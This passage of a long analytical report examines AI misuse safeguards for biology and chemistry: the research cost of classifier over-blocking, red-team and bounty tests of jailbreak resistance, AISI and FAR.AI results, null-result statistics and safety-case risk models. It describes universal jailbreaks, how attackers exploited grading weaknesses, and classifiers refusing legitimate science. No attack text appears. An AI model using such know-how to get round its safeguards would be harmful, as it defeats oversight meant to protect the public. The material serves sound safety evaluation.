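Sharma and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in practice. They collected 1,000 harmless chemistry questions from real chatbot users. The classifiers blocked 3.4 per cent of them, in addition to the 3.6 per cent that the model had refused. This additional rate is about nine times the 0.38 per cent for general traffic. The questions came from ordinary users, so the rate for professional chemists may well be higher.

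Filters disrupt projects with many steps more than single questions. If each of ten steps had an independent 20 per cent chance of being blocked, only about 11 per cent of projects would finish without interruption. But blocks probably cluster, because a filter that blocks one step of a project is likely to block the next. Some projects would then run smoothly while others, more likely those in virology, would be impossible.

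A developer can make a safeguard miss fewer harmful requests by letting it refuse more legitimate ones, or the reverse. An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, built to be as hard as possible to defeat, refused about 44 per cent of all traffic to the company's chatbot, which was too much for a product anyone could sell. A developer that reports a system's resistance to attack should therefore also give the refusal rate of the same version, preferably with a separate figure for scientists.

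### Whether the cost is too high

One objection to the limits is that false positives affect people who are working against disease. A blocked question can waste a day of a biologist's time and, more seriously, may delay a treatment. Both benchmarks counted refusals without measuring their effects, which may range from a minute spent rewording a question to the loss of an entire line of work.

Anthropic replies that misuse could be catastrophic, so preventing it is worth many errors. The argument is strong when put into numbers. Suppose that each of the 400 wrong blocks in the example takes an hour of a researcher's time, worth $100, for a total of $40,000. If a biological catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the blocks are worthwhile, even though only 1 in 200 was right, as long as stopping the two malicious users lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 25 million.

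But the result depends heavily on the assumption that each block delays work by only an hour. If just one of the 400 delays a useful drug and the delay costs $10 million, the required reduction in probability rises to about 1 in 100,000, or 250 times as much. The benefit may also be smaller than it appears, because a block achieves nothing if the attacker would have failed anyway or could have got the same help elsewhere. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and assuming a large enough catastrophe can make almost any restriction look worthwhile, in which case the calculation doesn't help a developer choose what to block.

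Because Fable 5 falls back to a weaker model, scientists and attackers both lose only the difference between the two models' answers. Critics who say the weaker model is far worse for research are therefore also giving a reason to think the restriction keeps something valuable from a skilled attacker. Likewise, defenders who say scientists lose little are giving a reason to think attackers lose little too. The two losses may not be equal, though, since a vaccine developer and an attacker may rely on different abilities.

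The argument that the risk of catastrophe justifies mistaken blocks is convincing only when those blocks provide some protection, and blocking a question about mitochondria provides none. Anthropic defended the June limits by saying that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone. That is a fair defence of a temporary measure, and the August revision supports it. It would have been a bad defence of leaving the limits in place, because so many of the blocks turned out to be unnecessary.

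Dual-use research is a harder case because blocking a request may deny real help to both a scientist and an attacker, however accurate the classifier is. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a public chatbot and a service for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard, and that no benchmark can determine the right refusal rate for either.

Unutmaz also objected that "one company can decide what questions we are allowed to ask", which measuring the harm to research would not resolve. The wide variation in refusal rates gives the objection some weight, since developers looking at similar risks have made very different decisions about the same research. A company that wants scientists to trust its decision could at least publish the share of professional biology it blocks.

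## Testing the limits against people trying to defeat them

A developer that accepts that its limits will hinder research still needs evidence that they stop people who try to get round them. Ordinary use provides little evidence, because few users try. Developers therefore rely on red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Anthropic has reported thousands of hours of attacks in which nobody fully defeated its classifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. The two organisations used different attackers, questions and definitions of success, so neither result refutes the other.

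### Choosing the attackers and the questions

How demanding a test is depends on who takes part. For Anthropic's first large test, Sharma and colleagues worked with HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including professors, experienced testers and motivated newcomers. Counting everyone invited would overstate the effort, because only an estimated 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

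Some of the conditions made the attackers' work easier than it would be in reality. Anthropic described the system's design to them and gave them two months. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had passed and let them try once more. A novice with a real plan would not get this feedback and might have to follow the instructions in a laboratory to find out whether they were right.

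Other conditions made the test less demanding. The top reward was $15,000, much less than a well-funded group could spend. Participants also earned the money by getting half the detail that an unprotected model would give, so they had no financial reason to seek more detailed answers.

The choice of questions also affects the result. Sharma and colleagues used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the questions themselves would not spread dangerous information. More than 30 reports contained a substantial answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. A developer could therefore make the same safeguards look much stronger or weaker by choosing different questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

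Testers should also attack the finished product, because the software around a classifier can fail, as it did in Anthropic's first test. Cunningham and colleagues found such faults in their own tests and recommend checking the whole system.

### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

Most of these tests reward people for finding a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues explain that a universal jailbreak provides what a non-expert would need from a model. The answers have to be reliable, because a non-expert cannot check them, and they have to cover nearly every step of a long process in enough detail to follow.

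Testers disagree on how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. Anthropic required detailed answers to all ten questions in its first test and all eight in later ones. Other testers accept 75 per cent of the questions in a subject. The same safeguards could therefore fail under the looser definition and pass under the stricter one.

Looking for universal jailbreaks mainly tests protection against novices. A trained scientist may need only one or two answers, and single answers were much easier to get. Even in the first test, where nobody found a universal jailbreak, dozens of reports contained a substantial answer to at least one question. A developer worried about skilled attackers should therefore also publish the success rate for each question.

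### Comparing answers with an unprotected model's

An attack can get past every safeguard and still produce a useless answer. Testers therefore compare the answer with what the model would have said without safeguards. In Anthropic's method, an unrestricted model first answers each question, and software turns the key points of its answers into a marking scheme. Another language model counts how many of these points appear in the attacker's answer. If the unrestricted model's answers contain 12 points on average, an attacker's answer with six of those points has half the detail and counts as a successful attack.

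How many questions count as answered depends heavily on the level of detail required. In the first test, nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. When Sharma and colleagues required about the same detail as an unprotected model's answers, no report met that standard on more than five questions.

Marking schemes of this kind have trouble separating harmless background from information that someone could act on. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than defeating the classifiers. They think many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. If so, the test overstated the attackers' success, but a grader can also understate it by missing a short answer that contains the one fact an expert lacks.

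Some attacks also make the model less competent. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions and found that its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack and to 49 per cent under another. But developers cannot rely on this loss for protection. The AI Security Institute reports that its universal jailbreaks drew out information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

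### Anthropic's tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 183 active participants in the first test spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs and adjusted it using participants' own accounts of their hours, which may be too high. None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions, even by the looser standard of half the detail. When the researchers combined each person's reports, the best participant had answered six questions by the stricter standard.

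In tests of an early prototype, no single method of altering the ten test questions got answers to all of them, but the prototype refused too much ordinary traffic to be usable. Anthropic tested a more practical version, built to block information about chemical weapons, with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

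The 86 per cent figure came from the automated test, for which the researchers had discarded every attack that failed to get a harmful answer from an unrestricted model. In the earlier comparison of layers, testers had often altered the questions so much that they were no longer useful, and only about 14 per cent of the attacks succeeded without classifiers. Success rates depend heavily on the sample of attacks, and neither percentage is the chance that a real attacker will succeed.

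In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public test of its chemical weapons classifiers. Four participants got the system to answer all eight questions, but only in the last two days, so a five-day test would have recorded no successes. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

The success rate also depends on who counts as an attacker. Anthropic's figures of 339 participants and about 3,700 hours cover only people who got past the first question. In total, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours trying the system. Four successes are 1.2 per cent of the smaller group but 0.03 per cent of the larger one. The smaller group better indicates what a capable attacker could do, since many of the others probably sent a few messages out of curiosity.

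### Anthropic's tests of 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used similar tests to compare four designs, including the system with probes that Anthropic developed for its products. They defined a serious vulnerability as an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found by bounty participants |
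|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours. None of them got it to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an undefended model would give. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

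The newer designs appear stronger, but testers found too few serious vulnerabilities to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system were no better than the two-classifier version, testers would still find one serious vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Even at the earlier pair's rate, they would do so about 12 per cent of the time. The rate per attempt also depends on how testers work, since someone who uses a script to send thousands of poor attempts lowers it without making the system any safer.

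Anthropic made the later tests harder for its systems to withstand. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers, and gave participants its old questions and marking schemes to practise on. The final system may therefore have faced better-prepared attackers than the earliest one.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier version in 569,000 attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Even a large test can therefore miss universal jailbreaks. The paper does not report a similar finding for the final system.

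### What zero successes can show

A standard calculation gives the most that a null result can rule out. Suppose that each attempt has the same chance p of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest plausible success rate p after n attempts with no successes, a statistician sets the probability of that result, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solves for p. When n is large, the answer is close to 3 divided by n, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero successes in 300 attempts is therefore compatible with a true success rate of just under 1 per cent.

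By the same rule, testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a single success to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets OpenAI's goal of fewer than one failure in 100,000.

Real attempts are not independent. A person who fails once usually tries something similar next, so the second failure adds little information. Suppose that the 300 attempts came from ten people who made 30 each. If every person either succeeded each time or failed each time, the test would really contain ten observations, and the upper limit would rise from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. With a more moderate correlation of 0.5 between one person's attempts, the 300 attempts would be worth about 19 independent ones, because

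300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5) ≈ 19

The upper limit would then be about 14 per cent.

Counting people is safer. Treating the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first test as independent gives an upper limit of about 1.6 per cent for the share of similar people who would find a universal jailbreak with similar effort. In the public test that followed, one of the 339 participants found a clear universal jailbreak, which is within this limit, although the two systems were different.

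Even if each attacker has only a small chance of success, someone may still succeed. If 1,000 attackers each had a 0.1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 63 per cent. That person could then share the method with the other 999. For a universal jailbreak, the average success rate therefore matters less than whether anyone finds one and how soon the developer notices.

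Testers can also apply the rule to hours. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours is compatible with a rate of one every 580 hours or so, which is about 14 weeks of full-time work. The test therefore does not rule out success by the patient attacker in OpenAI's threat modelling. This calculation assumes that every hour is equally productive, but attackers learn as they go and also run out of ideas, so the error could go in either direction.

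Statistical inference extends a result only to attempts like those in the test, so none of these limits applies to new kinds of attack. Attackers change their methods once the old ones stop working, which makes a null result less informative over time, even if the developer never changes the system.

### The AI Security Institute's expert hours

The AI Security Institute nearly always defeats the safeguards it tests, so it reports how long that takes. Its report on two years of testing came out on December 18, 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The institute compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its expert used a publicly known weakness to get the older system to comply with biological misuse requests at a high rate, which took 10 minutes. The newer system took more than seven hours and required a new universal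 jailbreak.

This is the best published evidence that biological safeguards have improved. The testers were skilled and worked for neither company. They also had unusual access to some systems. For example, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave them versions of the model that did not refuse requests for the tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. A real attacker would not have such help, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its own experts.

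But seven hours is only one working day. The comparison also uses only one test of each system, so some of the fortyfold difference may come from luck or from the particular expert. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

The strength of safeguards varies widely by subject and by company. Davies described one model whose safeguards took about five hours to defeat for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A result for biology therefore does not show that the same product's chemistry limits are equally strong. Safeguards on recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours to defeat. The institute also found that some systems answered certain prohibited requests without a jailbreak.

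The safeguards on more capable models are not much harder to defeat. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, the models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute attributes the improvement in safeguards mainly to the money and effort that companies put into them.

The expert hours reported for 2026 models concern hacking, where safeguards have often been weaker than in biology, so they can't replace new figures on biology. The institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

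### Outside tests of four developers' models

In June and July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI in the same way. The tests, reported in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), used 1,500 attacks built from mostly public techniques. Software assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The full set of questions covered five subjects, including chemistry and biology, with 72 questions in each. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the questions in one subject.

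| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These totals combine very different results for biology and chemistry. None of the random attacks was a universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. For chemistry, Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker with their tools could find one for about $102 on Grok 4.5 and $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two companies' protection for biology evidently did not extend to chemistry. An attacker whose requests Claude or GPT refused could also have switched to one of the less protected models.

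A limit calculated from random attacks does not apply to an expert. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8 per cent of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46 per cent of the expert-chosen ones. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.3 per cent. Timm and colleagues convert this into a minimum cost of $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That figure applies to someone searching the study's collection of attacks at random. A skilled attacker might spend much less or use a method outside the collection.

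Timm and colleagues also adjust their cost estimates to account for attacks that resemble each other. Ten successful attacks that are all versions of one idea reveal one weakness rather than ten, and the developer may be able to block them together. Similarly, a thousand similar attacks that fail do not test a thousand different approaches.

All 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance, so none of them changed in response to what the model did. Timm and colleagues therefore call their test a minimum standard and say that passing it does not prove a system secure. GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks in this test, including for hacking, although the AI Security Institute had found one earlier in the year. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in between, or the institute's testers may have succeeded because they could adapt their attacks.

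### Errors in automated grading

No team can read hundreds of thousands of answers, so most tests depend on automated graders. Timm and colleagues checked their grader against human judgements of 600 responses. It wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes, and it missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology.

Missing that many successes could hide a universal jailbreak. If the grader missed a third of the successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology question would score only about 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent required to count as universal. The actual effect is probably smaller, since a grader is more likely to miss a borderline answer than an obvious one. The test did find ten universal jailbreaks for biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of biology jailbreaks in the newer Grok and in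 Gemini is weaker evidence than it first appears.

Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not change the ranking of the models. Their human check supports this for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. It included 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the reviewers found no successful attacks in those responses after reading the disputed cases a second time. The reviewers were experts in red teaming rather than biology or chemistry, so they judged whether an answer was specific and usable but not whether it was correct.

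Anthropic's public test had a different fault. Its grader, a version of Claude, sometimes refused to grade the harmful material. It refused about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that correcting the fault would have changed the outcome of 0.26 per cent of submissions. A developer that had not checked the grader's records might have counted the refusals as evidence that its safeguards worked.

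### Self-testing and unpublished results

Anthropic wrote the questions for its own tests, built the graders, paid the attackers and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. Each of these gave it a chance to favour its own product. Anthropic did publish findings against its own interest, including the universal jailbreak in its public test and those that outside experts found for the two-classifier system, but readers still have to trust that it has not left out worse ones.

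Outside testers reduce this problem but depend on the companies for much of their access. Cunningham and colleagues thank the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI for attacking earlier versions of their system. Such testing improves the defences, but it could also make Anthropic's classifiers especially good at stopping the kinds of attack these testers use. FAR.AI's comparison would then somewhat overstate how well Claude resists other attackers.

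Testers also withhold results for safety. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's red team getting dangerous instructions from a model that had first refused. The New York Times, which originally reported the story, agreed not to name the model, so readers cannot tell whose safeguards failed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out more generally that secrecy about misuse evaluations may keep hazardous information from spreading but makes the evaluations' quality harder to check and their results harder to compare.

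Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. A company can publish who attacked its system, how long they spent, what pay and access they had, and how many questions they answered, without revealing their methods. FAR.AI went further by giving an unredacted report to the companies and offering it to governments and established researchers, which lets qualified people check the work without making the methods public.

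### Attackers who use AI

Some participants in Anthropic's first test already used other language models to develop their attacks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with software like this could do in a few hours what used to take an expert much longer, so the older estimates in expert hours may no longer be reliable.

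Automation also reduces the skill an attacker needs, if someone else has written the software. FAR.AI's cost estimates assume the attacker has its tools, and almost anyone could already afford the estimated cost of attacking the weaker models. But automated attacks tend to send many requests, and the system blocks most of them. A developer that watches for repeated blocks is therefore more likely to notice an automated attack than one that a patient person carries out by hand. Anthropic did not change its classifiers during the public test, so the attackers there did not have to worry about a response.

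Testers should report the number of requests, the amount of computing and the tools used, as well as the hours spent. A universal jailbreak that takes 100,000 blocked requests to find is much less worrying than one that takes 100, even if both take a day.

### Whether limits always break

One objection to relying on limits at all is that experts at the AI Security Institute have defeated every safeguard they have attacked. Davies says that attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders have made progress, and he thinks the field is a long way from solving the problem.

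Defenders of limits can reply that a safeguard that takes a specialist seven hours to defeat will still stop most people who try to misuse a model. The institute itself argues that strong defences on the most capable models can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. Developers can also fix weaknesses after someone reports them. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific cyber jailbreaks that the institute had found, according to the security company Penligent.

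This reply is correct for novices working alone, but it depends on successful methods staying private. A novice does not have to find a universal jailbreak if an expert publishes one. In the institute's own comparison, the older system took only 10 minutes to jailbreak because the weakness was already public. Repairs are also incomplete. Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6 and expected further work to uncover similar ones.

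The objection therefore holds against any claim that a limit is unbreakable, and no null result published so far could support such a claim. It does not show that limits are useless, because defeating them now takes much more effort for biology on some systems. That effort may be enough of an obstacle for a novice if the developer quickly finds and blocks methods that are spreading. The published tests provide much less reassurance about a skilled group with several weeks and automated tools.

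## Turning test results into a case for release

A developer learns from red-team results how long skilled people took to defeat its safeguards, but not whether that is long enough. Safeguards that take seven hours of expert work to defeat might deter nearly everyone who would misuse a model, or hardly any of the people who could do serious harm with it. To justify a release, the developer has to use the test results to estimate how much harm misuse would cause.

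A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues take their definition from a British Ministry of Defence standard, which ties the argument to a given application in a given environment. A case for a chatbot with filters therefore does not cover the same model without them, and the developer has to revise the case whenever the filters change.

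### Inability and mitigation

Google DeepMind's approach allows two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model could not give an attacker much help even without safeguards. In a mitigation case, the developer accepts that the model could help and argues that the safeguards keep attackers from getting that help.

An inability case is simpler, because the developer need not estimate how many attackers there are or how hard they will try. The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack and shows that the model does badly on them. But the testers may have underestimated what the model can do. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers raised a model's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving it tools and having it reason step by step. If someone finds a similar way to improve performance after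 release, the evidence of inability will be out of date even though the model is the same. Developers therefore leave a margin and prepare safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Shah and colleagues regard it as an open question how hard testers should try before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

The evidence for a mitigation case comes from red teaming. The simplest argument is that if the developer's own testers cannot get dangerous help from the model, attackers cannot either. Real attackers may try much harder, so Google DeepMind compensates by giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser settings. It also recommends keeping testers separate from the people who build the safeguards, since the two groups might otherwise share blind spots. Shah and colleagues concede that red teaming measures only how hard it is to reach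 a dangerous capability, and that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

A developer may need both arguments for one model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic in effect made an inability argument for novel weapons but had to rely on safeguards for known ones. As models improve, the case for release will have to depend more on safeguards.

### From testing time to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to use red-team results to estimate risk. It describes a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts only attempts that last more than two weeks.

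The developer first sets a threshold, T, for the harm it expects the model to add in a year, perhaps measured in deaths or financial damage. Company policies mostly use words such as "High", so someone has to turn the word into a number. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the model with its safeguards should be about as risky as an unprotected model at some lower level of capability, but they do not propose a number. The developer still has to decide how much risk from the weaker model was acceptable.

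Next, the developer measures how much effort it takes to get past the limits. Specialists write a set of requests that an attacker on a particular route would need to make, and testers try to get them answered. This gives a curve for each tester of requests answered against hours spent. The rules favour the testers, who may start with the easiest requests, reword or split requests, and see their score after each submission. Contractors receive a wage plus a bonus for success. They own no shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the release to go ahead.

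Banning testers' accounts would distort this measurement, because testers would spend less of their time looking for weaknesses. The developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds to their totals the time needed to replace a banned account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers cannot try.

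The test also has to adjust how often the developer fixes jailbreaks. The hypothetical developer updates its models against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester with a new jailbreak could finish the whole list of requests within a day, whereas a novice with a laboratory project can use only a few answers before having to do something else. In the test, the developer therefore updates its models after every three answered requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

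The developer then estimates how many attackers this effort would deter. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation an uplift model. It gives the expected harm in a year as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The chance of success after working for a time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. The developer calculates R once for a world without the model and once for a world with the safeguarded model, and the difference is the added risk. (Clymer and colleagues print the unrestricted model's success curve in the formula for the world without the model. This must be a slip, because the added risk could then never be positive.)

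The limits enter the calculation only as lost time:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

An attacker who needs r answers and can use Q of them a day would take r/Q days with an unrestricted model. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days. An attacker who persists reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some will give up before then.

In a hypothetical example, 100 novices a year start a project that needs 60 answers, and each can use one answer a day. With an unrestricted model, the project takes 60 days, and 20 of the 100 would persist that long. If evading the model's limits adds 90 days, only one of the 20 would persist for the full 150. The limits then stop 95 per cent of the people who would have finished, although any of them could have evaded the limits with enough patience. A safeguard that experts can always break may therefore still prevent most of the harm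 if the people trying to get past it are impatient.

### Watching the estimate after release

An estimate made before release soon goes out of date, because after release many more people can look for weaknesses and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues have the developer commit to three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps the red team working after release, with permission to search social media and black markets for jailbreaks as an attacker would. If the estimate is on course to exceed T, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

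Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary. To check it, they simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all the safeguards useless. Novices still needed time to complete their projects, so the risk took three months to pass the threshold, and a one-month response was fast enough. But that figure of three months depended on their inputs. If an attacker needed only a few days with the model, a one-month response would be much too late.

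### A worked example of response time

Suppose the model raises the chance of success by half a percentage point for each of the 20 finishers in the invented example. Averaged over all 100 attempts, the gain is 0.1 percentage points. An unrestricted model then adds 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 successes a year, or one every ten years. Limits that prevent 95 per cent of these added successes leave 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years. This is below the developer's threshold of 0.01, so the developer releases the model.

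Someone then publishes a universal jailbreak that cuts the time needed for evasion from 90 days to 10. Sixteen of the 20 will persist for 70 days, so the limits now stop only 20 per cent. If the developer fixes the weakness after a month, the total for the year is

(11/12 × 0.005) + (1/12 × 0.08) ≈ 0.011

The total has more than doubled and is above the threshold. One bad month contributed more than the other eleven put together.

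| Situation | Added successes per year |
|---|---|
| No limits | 0.1 |
| Limits stop 95 per cent all year | 0.005 |
| Shared jailbreak, fixed after one week | 0.006 |
| Shared jailbreak, fixed after one month | 0.011 |
| Shared jailbreak, fixed after three months | 0.024 |
| Shared jailbreak, never fixed | 0.08 |

With these numbers, the developer has about 24 days to notice and repair the jailbreak before the year's total passes 0.01. Quick repairs can also lower the total more than stronger limits do. If the limits stopped 99 per cent in normal months but still took a month to repair, the total would be about 0.0076, which is worse than keeping the 95 per cent limits and repairing them in a week.

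The example assumes that the risk jumps on the day the jailbreak appears and falls back on the day of the repair. This overstates the danger from slow projects, since nobody can complete 70 days of work in a month. That is why the risk in the simulation rose with a delay. The assumption understates the danger if attackers can collect all their answers in one afternoon, because everyone with a project under way that month could then keep using those answers after the repair.

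### How far the argument survives bad guesses

The developer measures only one input to this calculation, the time needed to evade the limits, and has to extrapolate even that beyond what the testers achieved. Clymer and colleagues would get the other inputs from expert surveys and tests of the model's capabilities.

The number of attempts per year is close to a guess. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025), which proposes another numerical score for the risk from language models, uses 30, the number of mass murders in the United States in 2017 according to FBI data. Hardly any mass murderers try to make a biological weapon, so this figure is a stand-in for the unknown number of attempts. The same method estimates damage from the casualties of past biological weapons, of which there are few examples. The gain from using a model is also very uncertain. The 2025 laboratory trial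 could not rule out that models made no difference to novices.

Errors in these inputs multiply. Suppose the number of attempts, the gain per attempt and the share of attackers whom the limits fail to stop could each be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, but the result could still be wrong by a factor of about 54 (10 to the power of √3). The true figure behind the estimate of 0.005 could then be anywhere from one added success every 11,000 years to one every four years. The threshold of 0.01 is well inside that range, so the developer has not shown that its model falls below the threshold.

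A wide margin would help, but it is hard to prove. To bring the estimate down to one-fiftieth of the threshold, the limits would have to stop 99.8 per cent of attackers. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take about 1,500 independent test attackers who all failed, whereas Anthropic's first large test had 183 active participants.

Comparisons are much more reliable, because the least certain guesses cancel out. In the example, a month-long failure multiplies the yearly risk by 2.25 whether there are ten attempts a year or 1,000, and regardless of how much damage each would do. That multiplier depends on how well the limits work before and after the jailbreak and how quickly the developer repairs them, and a developer can learn something about all of these. The method is therefore more convincing as a way to choose between safeguards than as proof that the remaining risk is acceptable.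 Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model.

They also list six assumptions and admit that some are false, but say that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution. At least two look difficult to treat that way:

- Attackers make the same requests as they would to an unrestricted model and simply spend longer on them. A sensible attacker would look up the most heavily guarded answers elsewhere and lose less time than the calculation assumes.
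- The number of attempts is fixed. A model with a reputation for being helpful could attract people who would otherwise not have tried.

The calculation also errs in the opposite direction by counting only lost time, although some people may stop because they fear that the company will report them. Zhang and colleagues observed that plausible but wrong answers often hindered people more than refusals did, and the calculation can represent this only as a delay. Making every assumption as pessimistic as possible would not solve the problem because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, estimates that are too cautious would keep raising false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.

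The largest gap in the example is trained attackers, since it covers only novices on one route to harm. The developer has to show separately that the model adds no serious risk in any other way. That would be hard for a model such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic thinks could probably speed up an expert team. Clymer and colleagues say their kind of case is difficult to justify where a few requests can lead to significant harm, and a trained scientist may need only a few answers.

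### Evidence for and against the claim that limits hold

A developer has to state whom a model's safeguards should stop, and for how long, before anyone can test whether they work. One universal jailbreak would refute the claim that nobody can break them. The developer could instead claim that breaking them would take a novice longer than nearly any novice would spend. A jailbreak that took experts weeks to find is compatible with that claim, as long as it stays private. The table breaks this more modest claim into parts.

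| What the developer has to show | Evidence in favour | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The case covers everyone who could gain much from the model | Specialists look for other attackers and routes and find little added risk | A trained scientist gets decisive help from a few permitted answers |
| The test questions match an attacker's needs | Outside specialists choose them | The limits block the test questions but not others that serve the same purpose |
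| Evading the limits takes longer than attackers will persist | Skilled, well-paid testers with automated tools fail for months | Ordinary users find or buy a working universal jailbreak |
| The tested safeguards are the ones in use | Testers repeat the main attacks on the finished product | A faulty setting leaves a safeguard switched off |
| The developer responds in time | Timed drills and dated records of past repairs | A known jailbreak still works after the promised deadline |
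| The limits remove most of the uplift | Novices with the limited model do little better than novices with only the internet | They do about as well as novices with an unrestricted model |

The test in the last row is the most direct, because it measures the help people actually get. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, safeguards seemed to hinder novices very little, but the developers may have meant to allow some of the dual-use tasks, so the result does not clearly show that the safeguards failed. A fairer test would use only requests that the developer's policy restricts and compare the same model with and without safeguards.

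For the third row, the AI Security Institute's published times are more reassuring about lone novices than about skilled groups.

A case can also fail because of its reasoning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives a checklist of "defeaters" (reasons to doubt an argument) for a developer claiming that its model cannot help with cyberattacks. Several apply equally to biology. One is circularity, where the designers of a test for some ability assumed from the start that AI systems lack it. Another is a key term that shifts its meaning. "Universal jailbreak" could easily be such a term, since testers define it differently. The checklist also recommends assigning a team member to challenge the argument throughout, to guard against groupthink.

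A developer that claims its safeguards hold could make that claim easier to judge by writing down in advance which findings would lead it to restrict the model. Otherwise it can explain away each failure, calling one jailbreak impractical and another unrepresentative, and no test result will count against the claim.

### Outside review

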